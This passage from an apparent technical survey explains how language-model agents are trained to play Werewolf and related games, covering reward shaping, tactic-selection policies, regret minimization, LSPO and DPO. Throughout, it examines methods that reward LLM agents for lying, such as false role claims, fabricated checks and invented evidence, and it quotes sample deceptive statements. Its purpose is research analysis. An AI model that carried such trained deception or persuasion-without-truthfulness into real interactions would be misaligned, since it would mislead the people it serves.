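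The SLA's selector cannot fall silent in this way, because the proposer writes every statement. Four copies of the selector could still develop a shared habit, such as always choosing the blandest candidate and suspecting players who speak in a livelier way. The three players that aren't copies make this habit less rewarding.

### Small rewards or the final result alone

Rewarding only the result would match the players' goal. Shaping rewards give earlier feedback but can shift the policy slightly away from winning. In the SLA, a win is worth 200 points more than a loss, so each point is worth half a percentage point of winning probability. If a false accusation gets an innocent player voted out and three village players join in, each Werewolf immediately receives 8 points. The selector could therefore learn to favour such a lie even if it lowered the chance of winning by almost 4 percentage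 points.

The distortion is modest, but the vote rewards probably shape the agent's statements more than their size suggests, because they come soonest after the discussion. They arrive within minutes, whereas the result may come days later in the game. Xu and colleagues did not train a selector on the result alone, so nobody knows how much of the agent's lying, or of its success, depends on the vote rewards.

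Training a whole language model only on the game's result has worked poorly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play one seat in Werewolf, in varying roles, against fixed opponents. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at around 0.38. When they instead rewarded players for identifying hidden roles and steering the group's votes, but not for winning, the win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1.

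The comparison is confounded because the second method also trained every player on one side together. It also does not apply directly to the SLA, whose selector only has to rank three finished sentences. A language model has to learn which words to produce, and a single win or loss gives far less information about that than about how to rank three sentences. The SLA might therefore have trained adequately without any shaping.

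In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Assassin in *Avalon*, another hidden-role game, did improve steadily when trained on game results alone. After its team has failed, the Assassin can still win by naming the player who is secretly Merlin, so a large part of its result depends on that one decision. The trained Assassin often gave short, agreeable replies during the game and saved its effort for the final guess. Most statements in Werewolf affect the result less directly.

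### Crediting one sentence for a whole game

A seven-player game that lasts two days contains more than 20 decisions, and training credits the final reward to every decision the learners made. A Werewolf who tells a clumsy lie on the first day may still win because the Doctor guarded the wrong player. According to *One Model, All Roles*, one team always wins a zero-sum game, regardless of how well it played. Early in training, a bad lie can therefore earn the full 100 points because the players who hear it are even less skilled.

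Averaging over many games removes this noise, but slowly. If a false Seer claim wins 75 per cent of the time in situations where the agent would normally win 70 per cent, its average advantage is 10 points, while the result of a single game varies around its average by about 87. It would take about 300 games for the 10 points to be two standard errors above zero. If a training step is one player's decision, 10 million steps cover several hundred thousand games. That is plenty for common situations, such as a Werewolf's first statement, but perhaps not for unusual ones.

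The wording of statements will vary across those 300 games, so the selector can pool their results only because similar statements have similar embeddings. However, two claims with opposite effects on the vote may also have similar embeddings. LSPO, by Xu and colleagues, addresses the problem by grouping similar statements into a single move before computing a strategy with a regret-based method.

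With a good critic, the policy can get useful feedback before the final reward arrives. Yu and colleagues calculate advantages from both the final reward and the change in the critic's estimates between successive decisions. If a player makes a false accusation, two others repeat it, and the critic's estimate rises from 40 to 65, the accusation can receive credit for those 25 points before anyone votes. But if the critic's estimates are wrong, training will credit the wrong sentences.

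Another remedy is to reward each statement for its effect on the listeners. Sarkar and colleagues asked every living crewmate, between messages, whom they would vote for. A crewmate's reward for speaking was

*B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to voting for the real imposter. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the speaker earns 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. For an imposter, Sarkar and colleagues reversed the sign.

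When rewarded only for winning and completing tasks, the model quickly lost any ability it had to identify imposters. The full method doubled the win rate. Most of the further gain came from directly training the crewmates to identify the imposter, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

The reward for speaking also did not depend on honesty. An invented sighting that convinced the other players earned the same reward as a true one. Crewmates therefore learned to say whatever was most convincing and sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter, even though their side gains most from accurate information.

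Zhang and colleagues rewarded the deceptive side in a similar way. In One Night Werewolf, they trained the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with them, to draw the other players' votes onto an innocent player of its choice. The share of votes for that player rose by 28.7 per cent for one model but by only 2.1 per cent for another. Because they counted votes rather than false statements, the Minion may have relied on insinuation as much as on lies. They warn that rewarding persuasion can increase an agent's influence without making what it says any truer, and suggest that deployed systems may need a separate constraint on truthfulness. The SLA has no such constraint, but its reward is also much less precise, since a lie that changes three votes earns a few points immediately and the rest of its credit depends on everything that happens afterwards.

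## Agents that pick a tactic before the sentence is written

A policy can pick from a fixed list of intentions, and the language model then writes a sentence to carry out that choice. Because the list is the same on every turn, the policy never has to score an unfamiliar sentence. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced this order with Cicero, an agent for a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances before they move. Cicero used planning and reinforcement learning to choose its moves, and its language model then wrote messages to fit them.

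### Thirteen actions for every situation

Xu and colleagues built a Werewolf agent of this kind in 2024 to compare with the SLA. Its policy picks one of 13 actions: target one of the seven players, claim to be a Werewolf, Seer, Doctor or Villager, withhold its role, or idle. The policy takes the same sorted record and role guesses as input as the SLA's selector does.

If an agent that isn't the Seer picks "claim to be a Seer", it intends a false role claim, and a reader can tell this from the action alone. But the actions on the list don't specify what the supposed Seer saw. In the sample turn, player_4 posed as the Seer and accused player_1, which would take two actions from the list. The policy can pick only one, so the language model decides whether to add the other.

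Xu and colleagues give the example of a Werewolf whose teammate has been accused. The Werewolf could defend the teammate, avoid the subject or join in the accusation, but none of the 13 actions reliably produces any of these responses. "Target player_3" might lead the model to attack the accuser, but it doesn't specify what to say about the teammate. Xu and colleagues think the agent won fewer games than the SLA because its actions are this coarse.

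### A three-player game, silent and with talk

*One Night Ultimate Werewolf* is a shorter game with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some players can swap role cards during the night. For example, a Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card. Each player wins or loses with the team of the card they hold at the end.

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a three-player version of the game in which Players 1 and 2 start as Werewolves and Player 3 starts as the Robber. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

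They first analyzed the game without discussion. In the equilibrium they found, the Robber swaps cards with one of the two Werewolves at random and then votes for that player, while the original Werewolves, Players 1 and 2, vote for each other. Player 1 benefits from voting for Player 2, their original teammate, whichever of them the Robber swapped with. If the Robber swapped with Player 1, then Player 1 is now on the village side and wants to eliminate a Werewolf, such as Player 2. If the Robber swapped with Player 2, then Player 1 is still a Werewolf and wants to eliminate Player 2, who is now the Robber. The player who lost the Werewolf card gets two votes, so the original Robber always wins, and each original Werewolf wins half the time.

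That reasoning fails if the Robber may have kept the card, because the two Werewolves are then still teammates. Once the Robber can talk, what matters is the probability α that the Werewolves give to "no swap" after listening. For suitable beliefs with α between 1/4 and 1/2, Jin and colleagues found an equilibrium in which each Werewolf votes for the original Robber with probability

*q* = (1 − 2α) / 2α,

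and the Robber's expected payoff is

1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²).

At α = 1/4 both Werewolves vote for the Robber, whose payoff is −1. At α = 1/3 the payoff is 0.25, and at α = 1/2 it reaches 1. (Each Werewolf is indifferent between the two possible votes in these equilibria, so *q* does not simply follow suspicion.)

The payoff depends on what the Werewolves believe happened in the night, not on what the Robber did. A Robber who always swaps does best by misleading them into believing there is an even chance that no swap happened. Deception is clearly rewarded here, but the example is little evidence of how often a player should lie. Jin and colleagues take the beliefs as given and do not work out which statements would produce them, or whether Werewolves who understand the Robber's incentives would believe those statements. Talking also earns the Robber at most 1, which silence already guaranteed.

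### Six tactics learned from stored games

Jin and colleagues sorted their agent's discussion tactics into evidence, accusation and defence, each with an honest and a deceptive form. A tactic is honest if it fits what the speaker knows or believes, and deceptive if it contradicts that. On each turn, a language model guesses everyone's role, the trained policy picks one of the six tactics, and the language model writes a statement that follows it.

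Jin and colleagues trained the policy on stored games because playing new ones with language models was too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4 played 120 five-player games and chose a tactic at each of the 15 turns per game, for a total of 1,800 choices. Each choice counted as +1 if the player went on to win, −1 if the player lost and 0 if the game was a draw.

The training method, Conservative Q-Learning, estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *z*), the reward to expect after choosing tactic *z* in situation *s*. Stored games make this risky. If GPT-4 never tried an honest defence in some situation, the network may value that tactic far too highly, and no new game will expose the mistake. The method therefore adds a penalty to the training error:

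log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *z*) − *Q*(*s*, *z*\*),

where the sum runs over all six tactics and *z*\* is the one GPT-4 chose. If all six have value 0, the penalty is log 6, or about 1.79. Raising the value of an untried tactic to 2 increases the penalty to 2.52, while raising the value of GPT-4's own choice to 2 cuts it to 0.52. The policy can still prefer one of GPT-4's tactics to another, but it has little reason to try something GPT-4 did not do.

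GPT-4's own habits therefore matter a great deal. Jin and colleagues counted them by starting role, as percentages of the tactics chosen:

| Starting role | Deceptive evidence | Deceptive accusation | Deceptive defence | All deceptive tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 39.1 | 24.2 | 11.9 | 75.2 |
| Robber | 12.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| Insomniac | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Villager | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
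| Seer | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Troublemaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The Robber and the Insomniac can look at their cards again during the night. Jin and colleagues think these two roles deceive more than the rest of the village because some players in them discover that they have become Werewolves.

Prompted GPT-4 chose to deceive on three out of four Werewolf turns before any policy training. This count covers only the training games, so it doesn't show whether the learned policy deceives more or less than GPT-4.

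Jin and colleagues then tested several versions of the agent as Player 3 in five-player games. The other four players used a language model with role guesses but no tactics.

| How Player 3 decides what to say | Win rate among Gemini players | Win rate among GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Role guesses, no tactic | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Random tactic | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Language model picks the tactic | 0.62 | 0.37 |
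| Trained policy picks the tactic | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Among the Gemini players, most of the gain came from prompting the language model to name a tactic before speaking, without any training. The trained policy added 8 points there and 13 among the GPT-4 players. With 30 games per result, the standard error of each difference is about 12 points, so chance could explain either gap. Among the Gemini players, Player 3 received 1.10 votes per game with either the trained policy or the prompted choice, so the extra wins, if real, did not come from attracting less suspicion.

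In five-player games with preset roles and night actions, the trained policy beat the other versions on both sides, but it helped the village more than the Werewolves. In the three-player game, Jin and colleagues measured exploitability by adding up how much each player could gain from switching to a best response. Agents with the trained policy were less exploitable than those that picked tactics by prompting. However, weak play can also score well on this measure. Gemini agents scored better than GPT-4 agents because their two Werewolves more often both voted for the Robber, who then had no better response.

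In one pair of transcripts, a player who started as the Robber had swapped cards and become a Werewolf. The agent without tactics announced the swap and named the other player, which was close to confessing. For the trained agent, the policy picked deceptive evidence as the tactic, and the model claimed to have checked player2 the previous night and wrote, "He is not the Werewolf." This fabricated check also wins player2's goodwill.

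### Outlines learned from human games

A single label such as "deceptive accusation" leaves the language model to choose the target and the story. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that specifies much more. The agent plays a nine-player game with three Werewolves, three Villagers, a Seer, a Witch who can save one player and poison another, and a Hunter who can usually shoot someone when leaving the game.

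A language model called the Listener reduces each speech to a table with a row for every player and columns for attributes such as role and past actions. The trained policy, called the Thinker, reads these tables, picks votes and night actions, and outlines its own speech by filling in a table of the same kind. A second language model, the Presenter, turns the outline into a speech.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, Players 3 and 7 are Werewolves, and Player 8 has claimed to be the Seer and accused Player 7. Player 3 responds by also claiming to be the Seer, reporting a check that cleared Player 9, and accusing Player 8. The outline can handle this case by storing the false role claim, the fabricated check and the accusation as separate entries.

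Wu and colleagues trained the Thinker to imitate players in about 18,800 recorded human games and to win in self-play. During self-play, the Thinker's outlines went directly into the other players' records without passing through a language model. This made training fast, but the policy learned the value of lying in games where every listener understood a lie exactly as intended.

Unlike the SLA's reward, this one rewards deception directly. Any player who claims a village-side role receives 0.5, so a Werewolf is rewarded for making a false role claim. Werewolves also earn more when the village players' models rate them as more likely to hold a village role, and being taken for the Seer earns four times as much as being taken for a Villager. Winning gives a Werewolf 4 points.

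When Wu and colleagues let the weight on imitating humans fall to zero, leaving only reinforcement learning, Werewolves stopped falsely claiming to be the Seer. They explain that this claim is hard to make convincingly and hard for reinforcement learning to improve, while posing as a Villager is easier. They kept a small weight on imitation to the end of training, which preserved the Seer claim because human players make it. Posing as a Villager is also a false role claim, so the kind of lie may have changed much more than the number of lies.

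Outlines helped GPT-4 avoid obvious blunders when it spoke as a Werewolf, such as admitting to being one. Human judges found no such blunder in 66.7 per cent of its speeches without an outline and 96.2 per cent with one. GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 24.8 to 28.6 per cent. But in games among AI players, adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate as a Werewolf from 53.4 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4's only from 73.6 to 78.4 per cent. The Thinker also chooses votes and kills, so much of GPT-3.5's gain may not come from better lying.

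Wu and colleagues also compared the Thinker with adapted versions of two rival designs:

| What the policy does | Overall win rate | As the village | As Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a full outline (Thinker) | 53.5% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| Picks one of three outlines by GPT-4 (after the SLA) | 47.8% | 37.4% | 67.7% |
| Passes on only the speaker's next action (after Cicero) | 34.4% | 28.5% | 47.9% |

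All three policies make their choice before the final speech is written. The version modelled on the SLA chose among outlines instead of finished statements, and it learned from stored games instead of self-play. The results suggest that a policy does better when it composes its own outline and that a planned action gives too little guidance for a speech, but they do not show whether it is better to choose before or after writing.

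### A trained vote and an untrained speech

A later agent nevertheless guides its speech with little more than a planned action. In *DVM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) divide the work among a Predictor that guesses roles, a Decider that picks votes and night actions, and a Discussor that writes the speech from the Decider's choice and the state of the game. They trained the Predictor and the Decider on the human games that Wu's team had collected, and then through self-play. They did not train the Discussor, a 6-billion-parameter language model.

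Part of the Decider's reward depends on its whole sequence of decisions in a game. This part is proportional to *WR* − 0.5, where *WR* is the win rate of human players who made the same sequence. A second version rewards the agent for staying close to a target win rate, so that a game designer can set the difficulty. When Zhang, Lan and colleagues raised the target, the agent's win rate rose too, though it did not match the target. Putting the target in other agents' prompts had little effect.

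With the target set to 100 per cent, they ran 30 games for each kind of role, and the Thinker controlled the remaining players:

| Agent | Werewolf | Villager | Other village roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 60.0% | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| Thinker | 63.3% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| DVM | 66.6% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

DVM won eight more games out of 30 than the Thinker as Villagers, but only one more as Werewolves. Better role guesses account for much of the Villagers' success, since their win rate fell to 46 per cent without the Predictor. The Werewolves may have gained so little because they depend more on what they say, which DVM leaves to an untrained model, but 30 games are too few to be confident.

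DVM's policy picks an action, such as a vote against Player 4. The Discussor, not the policy, then chooses whether to support that vote with an honest suspicion or a fabricated check.

### Picking before or after writing

| Agent | What the policy picks | Where the decision to lie appears |
|---|---|---|
| SLA | One of three finished statements | Only in the wording and private reasoning |
| 13-action agent | One of 13 actions | In the action, for role claims only |
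| One Night agent | One of six tactics | In the label |
| Thinker | An outline covering every player | In the entries for roles and checks |
| DVM | A vote or night action | Only in the wording |

The SLA's one clear advantage is that its selector evaluates the exact words the other players will hear, so nothing can go wrong between the choice and the speech. Xu and colleagues found that their Werewolf agents sometimes accidentally revealed their role, because the model first reasons as a Werewolf and then has to speak as someone else. With three candidates to choose from, the selector can reject one that reveals the role.

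An agent that picks a tactic first depends on the language model to carry it out. *InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models do this in *Avalon* by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose intentions from a list and then speak. Human judges rated 47.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8 per cent of GPT-4's as good. Those figures understate how often the models followed their intentions, because judges also marked down speeches that just copied the intention or got a fact of the game wrong. GPT-4 strayed from its chosen intention about 15 per cent of the time. Newer models probably follow such instructions better.

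Wu and colleagues check each speech before anyone hears it. The Listener converts the draft back into a table, and a filter compares that table with the outline. The speaker's claims about themselves must match exactly. If the draft fails, the Presenter tries again, and after too many failures the program writes a speech from fixed rules. The filter is less strict about anything the outline does not mention, so an unplanned lie about another player could still get through.

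Picking the tactic first helps researchers study deception mainly because the choice is recorded. They can count how often the One Night policy picks a deceptive tactic without reading any speeches. For the SLA, they have to check every statement against the agent's private record. The private reasoning attached to each candidate helps, but it is also free text that needs interpreting.

A label records the tactic the agent intended, which may differ from what it said. If a policy picks deceptive tactics on 75 turns out of 100 and the language model carries out 85 per cent of them, the other players hear about 64 intended deceptions, plus any falsehoods in turns labelled honest. Labels can also be too broad. "Deceptive evidence" covers a false role claim, a fabricated check and vaguer attempts to mislead, so counting one kind of lie still requires reading the speeches.

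Cicero's plans allow a similar comparison. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) read Cicero's intended moves directly from the program but asked human players for theirs, since they had no other way to get them. They also compared players' promises with their final moves, and counted each promised move that was missing as a broken commitment. They note that a broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie, because the player may have changed plans after making the promise.

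A fixed list also limits what an agent can try. The six One Night tactics include no option for concealment, which *InterIntent* lists separately from deception. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a Seer who wanted to stay hidden used a deceptive accusation to cast suspicion on another player. Someone counting labels would record this as deception, though another agent might have kept quiet in the same situation.

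Free-form plans don't restrict an agent to a fixed list of tactics, but they make its tactics harder to count. In *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a language model writes private thoughts of up to 25 words to guide its next statement, and the prompt allows deception when it suits the role. These thoughts can describe almost any play, including how to treat an accused teammate, but someone has to read them to know whether they propose a lie. As a compromise, Jin and colleagues suggest extracting the tactics automatically from game logs, and LSPO does something close to this.

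## Latent space policy optimization

Latent space policy optimization (LSPO) takes its list of tactics from statements the language model has already made in play. It then retrains the model so that the next list can include tactics the model rarely or never used before. The SLA can't do this because its proposer never changes.

### Three proposals in a five-option game

Xu and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard to illustrate the problem. Each of the game's five options beats two others and loses to the other two. Rock beats Scissors and Lizard, Paper beats Rock and Spock, Scissors beats Paper and Lizard, Spock beats Rock and Scissors, and Lizard beats Paper and Spock. At equilibrium, a player chooses each option a fifth of the time.

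An agent built like the SLA learns the best mix of three actions proposed by the language model. If the proposals are always Rock, Paper and Scissors, it learns to play each a third of the time, which is the equilibrium of the three-option game but not of the full game. An opponent who always plays Spock beats Rock and Scissors but loses to Paper, gaining an average of a third of a point per round. That is about as much as an opponent could gain from GPT-4's habit of playing Rock.

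Some sets of proposals are much worse. If the model offers Rock, Scissors and Lizard, Rock beats both of the others, so the selector learns to play Rock every time. An opponent can then win every round with Paper or Spock. Five of the ten possible sets of three contain an option that beats the other two.

LSPO covered all five options after three rounds of training and learned the equilibrium. The test slightly overstates its advantage, since anyone who knows there are five options can ask for five candidates. A proposer that varied its three suggestions from game to game would also eventually cover all five, so the SLA fails here only if its proposer keeps omitting the same two. But language models do tend to repeat such omissions, and in Werewolf nobody knows how many candidates would be enough.

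### From 1,000 games to a handful of moves

The first round of LSPO starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, playing 1,000 games. On each speaking turn, it writes three candidate statements, and the program picks one at random for the other players to hear. The program stores the situation and all three candidates for fine-tuning later. A game has about six statements on the first day and four on the second, if there is one, so 1,000 games produce very roughly 6,000 to 10,000 stored turns.

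An OpenAI model then turns each statement into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and an algorithm called *k-means* sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every statement to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make

Σ ‖*e*(*x*) − *μ*(*x*)‖²

small, where *e*(*x*) is the embedding of statement *x*, *μ*(*x*) is the centre of its group, and the sum runs over all statements.

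Xu and colleagues cluster each role's statements separately. Werewolves get three clusters in the first round, and the Seer, Doctor and Villagers get two each. Every later round adds one cluster per role. The simplified game treats each cluster, called a *latent strategy*, as a single move. Votes and night actions need no clustering because they are already choices from a short list of players.

This greatly reduces the number of possible discussions. If two Werewolves and four village players are alive on the first day, the simplified game has 3² × 2⁴ = 144 possible discussions, while the real game has a practically unlimited number. By the third round, with five clusters for Werewolves and four for everyone else, the simplified game has 6,400.

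LSPO relies on the idea that players can say almost anything but have only a few strategies worth using. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) studies such games in theory and gives a learning algorithm whose running time per round doesn't grow with the total number of strategies. LSPO has no comparable guarantee. K-means groups statements by similar wording, and those groups may not be the ones that matter for winning.

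### Regret and how it becomes a strategy

LSPO solves the simplified game with *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a self-play method that *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) credits with the most successful poker programs. *Regret* is how much better a player would have done by choosing a different action.

Let *I* stand for everything a player knows at some decision, and *a* for one of the available moves. In round *t* of self-play, *v*ₜ(*I*) is the payoff the player can expect from following the current strategy, and *v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) is the payoff from choosing *a* for certain at this point and following the strategy afterwards. CFR weights both values by how likely the other players and chance are to bring about *I*, assuming that the player in question does everything possible to get there. That assumption is the "counterfactual" part. The regret for *a* adds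 up the differences over all rounds so far:

*R*(*I*, *a*) = Σₜ [ *v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) − *v*ₜ(*I*) ].

A positive total means that *a* would have beaten the strategies the player actually used. *Regret matching* turns these totals into the next round's probabilities:

*p*(*I*, *a*) = *R*⁺(*I*, *a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*I*, *b*),

where *R*⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all available moves *b*. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses among them evenly.

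Suppose a Werewolf has three latent strategies: posing as the Seer, passing as a Villager, and accidentally revealing its role. Their regrets are 6, 2 and −4. The positive regrets add up to 8, so the strategies' probabilities are 6/8 = 0.75, 2/8 = 0.25 and 0.

In the next round, the other players have adapted and the three moves are worth 4, 8 and 1. The Werewolf's mix earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Subtracting 5 from each move's value gives −1, 3 and −4. Adding these to the regrets brings them to 5, 5 and −8, so the Werewolf now divides its statements evenly between the first two moves. If the other players start to see through false Seer claims, the regret for that move keeps falling and the Werewolf uses it less often.

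The strategy can swing back and forth between rounds, but its average over all rounds converges to a Nash equilibrium, as *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) explains. The usual proof covers two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to seven-player Werewolf. Treating each team as one player doesn't fully solve this, because village teammates don't share their private information. CFR can still work without the proof. The program Pluribus used a form of it to beat professionals at six-player poker.

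### Filling in the regrets with a network

Even the simplified game is too big to calculate in full. Each of the six living players can vote for one of five others or abstain, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of votes. Combined with the 144 discussions, that makes 6.7 million versions of the first day, not counting the night.

*Deep CFR* replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that estimates them. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes the standard cycle, in which the program explores a sample of the possible games, stores the regrets in a buffer, and trains a network from scratch to predict their accumulated totals. A second buffer keeps the strategies from each round so another network can learn their average. If the first buffer is large enough, the average regret is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on the network's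 prediction error.

Xu and colleagues had to cut the search further. Their program plays complete games, then returns to each decision and tries alternatives only a few moves deep. Past that depth, every player follows the previous strategy until the game ends, and the final payoff counts as the alternative's value. The estimated value of a false claim on the first day may therefore depend on the chance outcomes of a few later votes and kills. Each role's network has to average out this noise, learning from a buffer of up to 500,000 samples.

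It isn't clear how the networks use what players said. In the 2025 paper, the numerical description of a situation covers the player's number and role, the round and phase, who is alive, night actions, announcements and votes, but not the discussion. If the networks received only this information, a false claim could not influence anyone's vote in the simplified game, and the regret for making it would be mostly noise. The paper also mentions "deductions", which presumably means guesses about roles, so the discussion may reach the networks that way.

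The payoffs are the rewards for the real game. Besides the 300 points for winning or losing, village players gain 20 points for a correct vote and lose 20 for a wrong one. Each player gains 5 for surviving a round and loses 10 for being voted out. Each player also gains 5 when an opponent goes out and loses 5 when a teammate does.

These rewards give Werewolves less reason than the SLA's did to make false accusations for their own sake. Under the SLA's rewards, getting an innocent player voted out could be worth as much to a Werewolf as a 4-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning. It now earns 5 points, which is worth an increase of less than 1 percentage point because a win and a loss are 600 points apart.

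### The sign of the regret

Once the networks can estimate regrets, the program returns to the stored turns. It looks up which cluster each of the three candidates belongs to and uses that cluster's regret to decide which candidates the model should prefer.

The 2025 paper contradicts itself at this step. According to the text, the preferred statements are those with lower regret. But under the paper's formula, regret measures how much better a move would have done than the current strategy, and regret matching gives more probability to moves with higher regret. In the example with regrets of 6, 2 and −4, following the text would train the Werewolf to reveal its role, the only move to which regret matching gives zero probability.

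The two official web pages for the paper by Xu and colleagues link to neither code nor a correction, so the published record doesn't settle what the program did. But the only reading that makes sense is to prefer the statement whose latent strategy earns more, which means higher regret as the formula defines it. The paper's wording may come from the everyday sense of regretting a choice one has made. If regret meant the gap between the best available move and the chosen one, lower would indeed be better, and the preferred statement would be the same.

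The results also fit this reading. Xu and colleagues report that statements revealing the Werewolf's role formed their own cluster in the first round and later disappeared, while the win rate rose. Training on reversed labels should have had the opposite effect.

### Training the preference into the model

LSPO fine-tunes the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. For each pair, training tries to reduce

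*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*) ) ] ).

- *x* is the situation, meaning the game record and the instructions.
- *y*₁ is the preferred statement and *y*₂ the rejected one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes *y* in situation *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, the *reference model*.
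- *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. LSPO uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then makes the model twice as likely to write the preferred statement and half as likely to write the rejected one, the bracket becomes 2 log 2, or 1.39. Multiplying by 0.1 and applying σ gives about 0.53, so the loss falls to 0.63.

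*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows where *β* comes from. DPO assumes that each answer has some reward *r*, and that the ideal model is

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* ).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two statements, and one has a reward 0.11 higher than the other. When *β* is 0.1, the ideal model writes the better statement three times as often as the other. The ratio is about 1.7 when *β* is 0.2 and about 9 when *β* is 0.05.

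This creates a problem for an agent meant to mix its strategies. Regret matching in the first example gave a ratio of three false Seer claims to every statement in which the Werewolf passes as a Villager, but a preference label records only which of the two is better. If the label favours the Seer claim every time this situation comes up, DPO keeps pushing the agent past three to one, towards always making the claim. At that ratio, the pressure from each pair has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.47 of its maximum. For DPO to settle at three to one, only about 53 per cent of the labels should favour the claim.

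In practice, the model stops well short of "always" because it trains for only two passes over the data at a very small learning rate. The final mix therefore depends on when training ends as well as on the strategy CFR computed. LSPO could thus replace one predictable habit with another, which is the fault CFR was supposed to correct. Differences between situations will hide some of this predictability, since the regrets and labels change with the state of the game.

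After fine-tuning, the new model plays again, the program clusters its new statements with one more cluster per role, and the cycle repeats.

### How retraining reaches new strategies

DPO can only compare statements the model has already written, so it cannot directly teach the model anything absent from the 1,000 games, but it can make rare statements common. If the model poses as the Seer on one Werewolf turn in fifty, the SLA's selector can use the claim only on those turns. LSPO can learn from these few examples that the claim works and make the model propose it much more often. Once the claim is common, variations on it begin to appear, and a later round can place some of them in their own cluster.

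The contents of the clusters are better evidence of new strategies than their growing number, because k-means returns as many clusters as it is set to return, and LSPO raises that number by one each round. Statements in which a Werewolf defends a teammate and turns suspicion on someone else formed a separate cluster only after the first round.

Extra clusters are useful even when the language model generates no new statements. With the Werewolf's first three clusters, the vague diversion and the quiet statement from the SLA's sample turn would probably both count as passing for a Villager. They would then share the same regret, so LSPO could not learn to prefer one over the other. A separate cluster for diversions lets LSPO compare them.

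### What clustering loses

Losing the identity of the accused player does the most damage. "I am the Seer, and player_1 is a Werewolf" has a very similar embedding to the same sentence about player_5, but one may accuse the real Seer and the other a Villager whom everybody trusts. Suppose accusing the Seer is worth 40 points to the Werewolf and accusing the Villager is worth −20, and the model writes both equally often. In the simplified game, they become a single move worth the average, 10. If the safer move of passing as a Villager is worth 5, the program will label even the bad accusation as better, and DPO will make both accusations more common.

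Clusters can also combine different lies. In the first round, one of the Werewolf's clusters contained false claims to be either the Seer or the Doctor, so LSPO could not learn to prefer one claim to the other.

True and false reports are also hard to tell apart, because a competent liar tries to sound like the real Seer. Clustering statements by role solves part of this. Any Seer claim by a Werewolf is false, and the Seer's own claims are normally true, so true and false claims become different moves for the speaker. Deciding what listeners should see is harder. If the simplified game showed them that a statement came from one of the Werewolf's clusters, it would reveal the speaker's role. Merging true and false Seer claims into a single public move would keep the role secret, but it would also hide details that can expose a lie, such as a reported check that contradicts the previous day's.

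*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon et al., 2026) provides some evidence that a statement's embedding reveals little about the speaker's purpose. The researchers ran eight-player Werewolf games with four language models and secretly gave one player one of three goals: help its own team, only survive, or help the other side. They then embedded the players' private reasoning and public statements separately. The reasoning fell into distinct regions according to the goal, while the statements overlapped heavily. For example, Seers secretly working for the Werewolves built trust by reporting genuine checks before inventing others. The main exception to this overlap was Werewolves who were trying to lose and openly revealed their role.

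That experiment used a different embedding model and measured players' goals, not whether each statement was true, so it doesn't show how many lies LSPO's clusters miss. It does suggest that embedding the private reasoning along with each candidate, as the SLA did, was the right choice. LSPO clusters only the statements, which mostly don't reveal a player's intentions.

### Where the policy sits during play

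During play, a finished LSPO agent uses only the fine-tuned Llama model, which reads the game record, reasons privately and writes a statement. The clusters and regret networks are used only in training. No separate selector chooses what the agent says, because training has already built the selector's preferences into the model.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version without fine-tuning that, unlike the fine-tuned one, has a selector. The learned policy draws a latent strategy, and the program then shows the language model earlier statements from that cluster to imitate. The One Night agent's policy also picks a tactic before the model writes, but its tactics come from a hand-written list instead of clustering.

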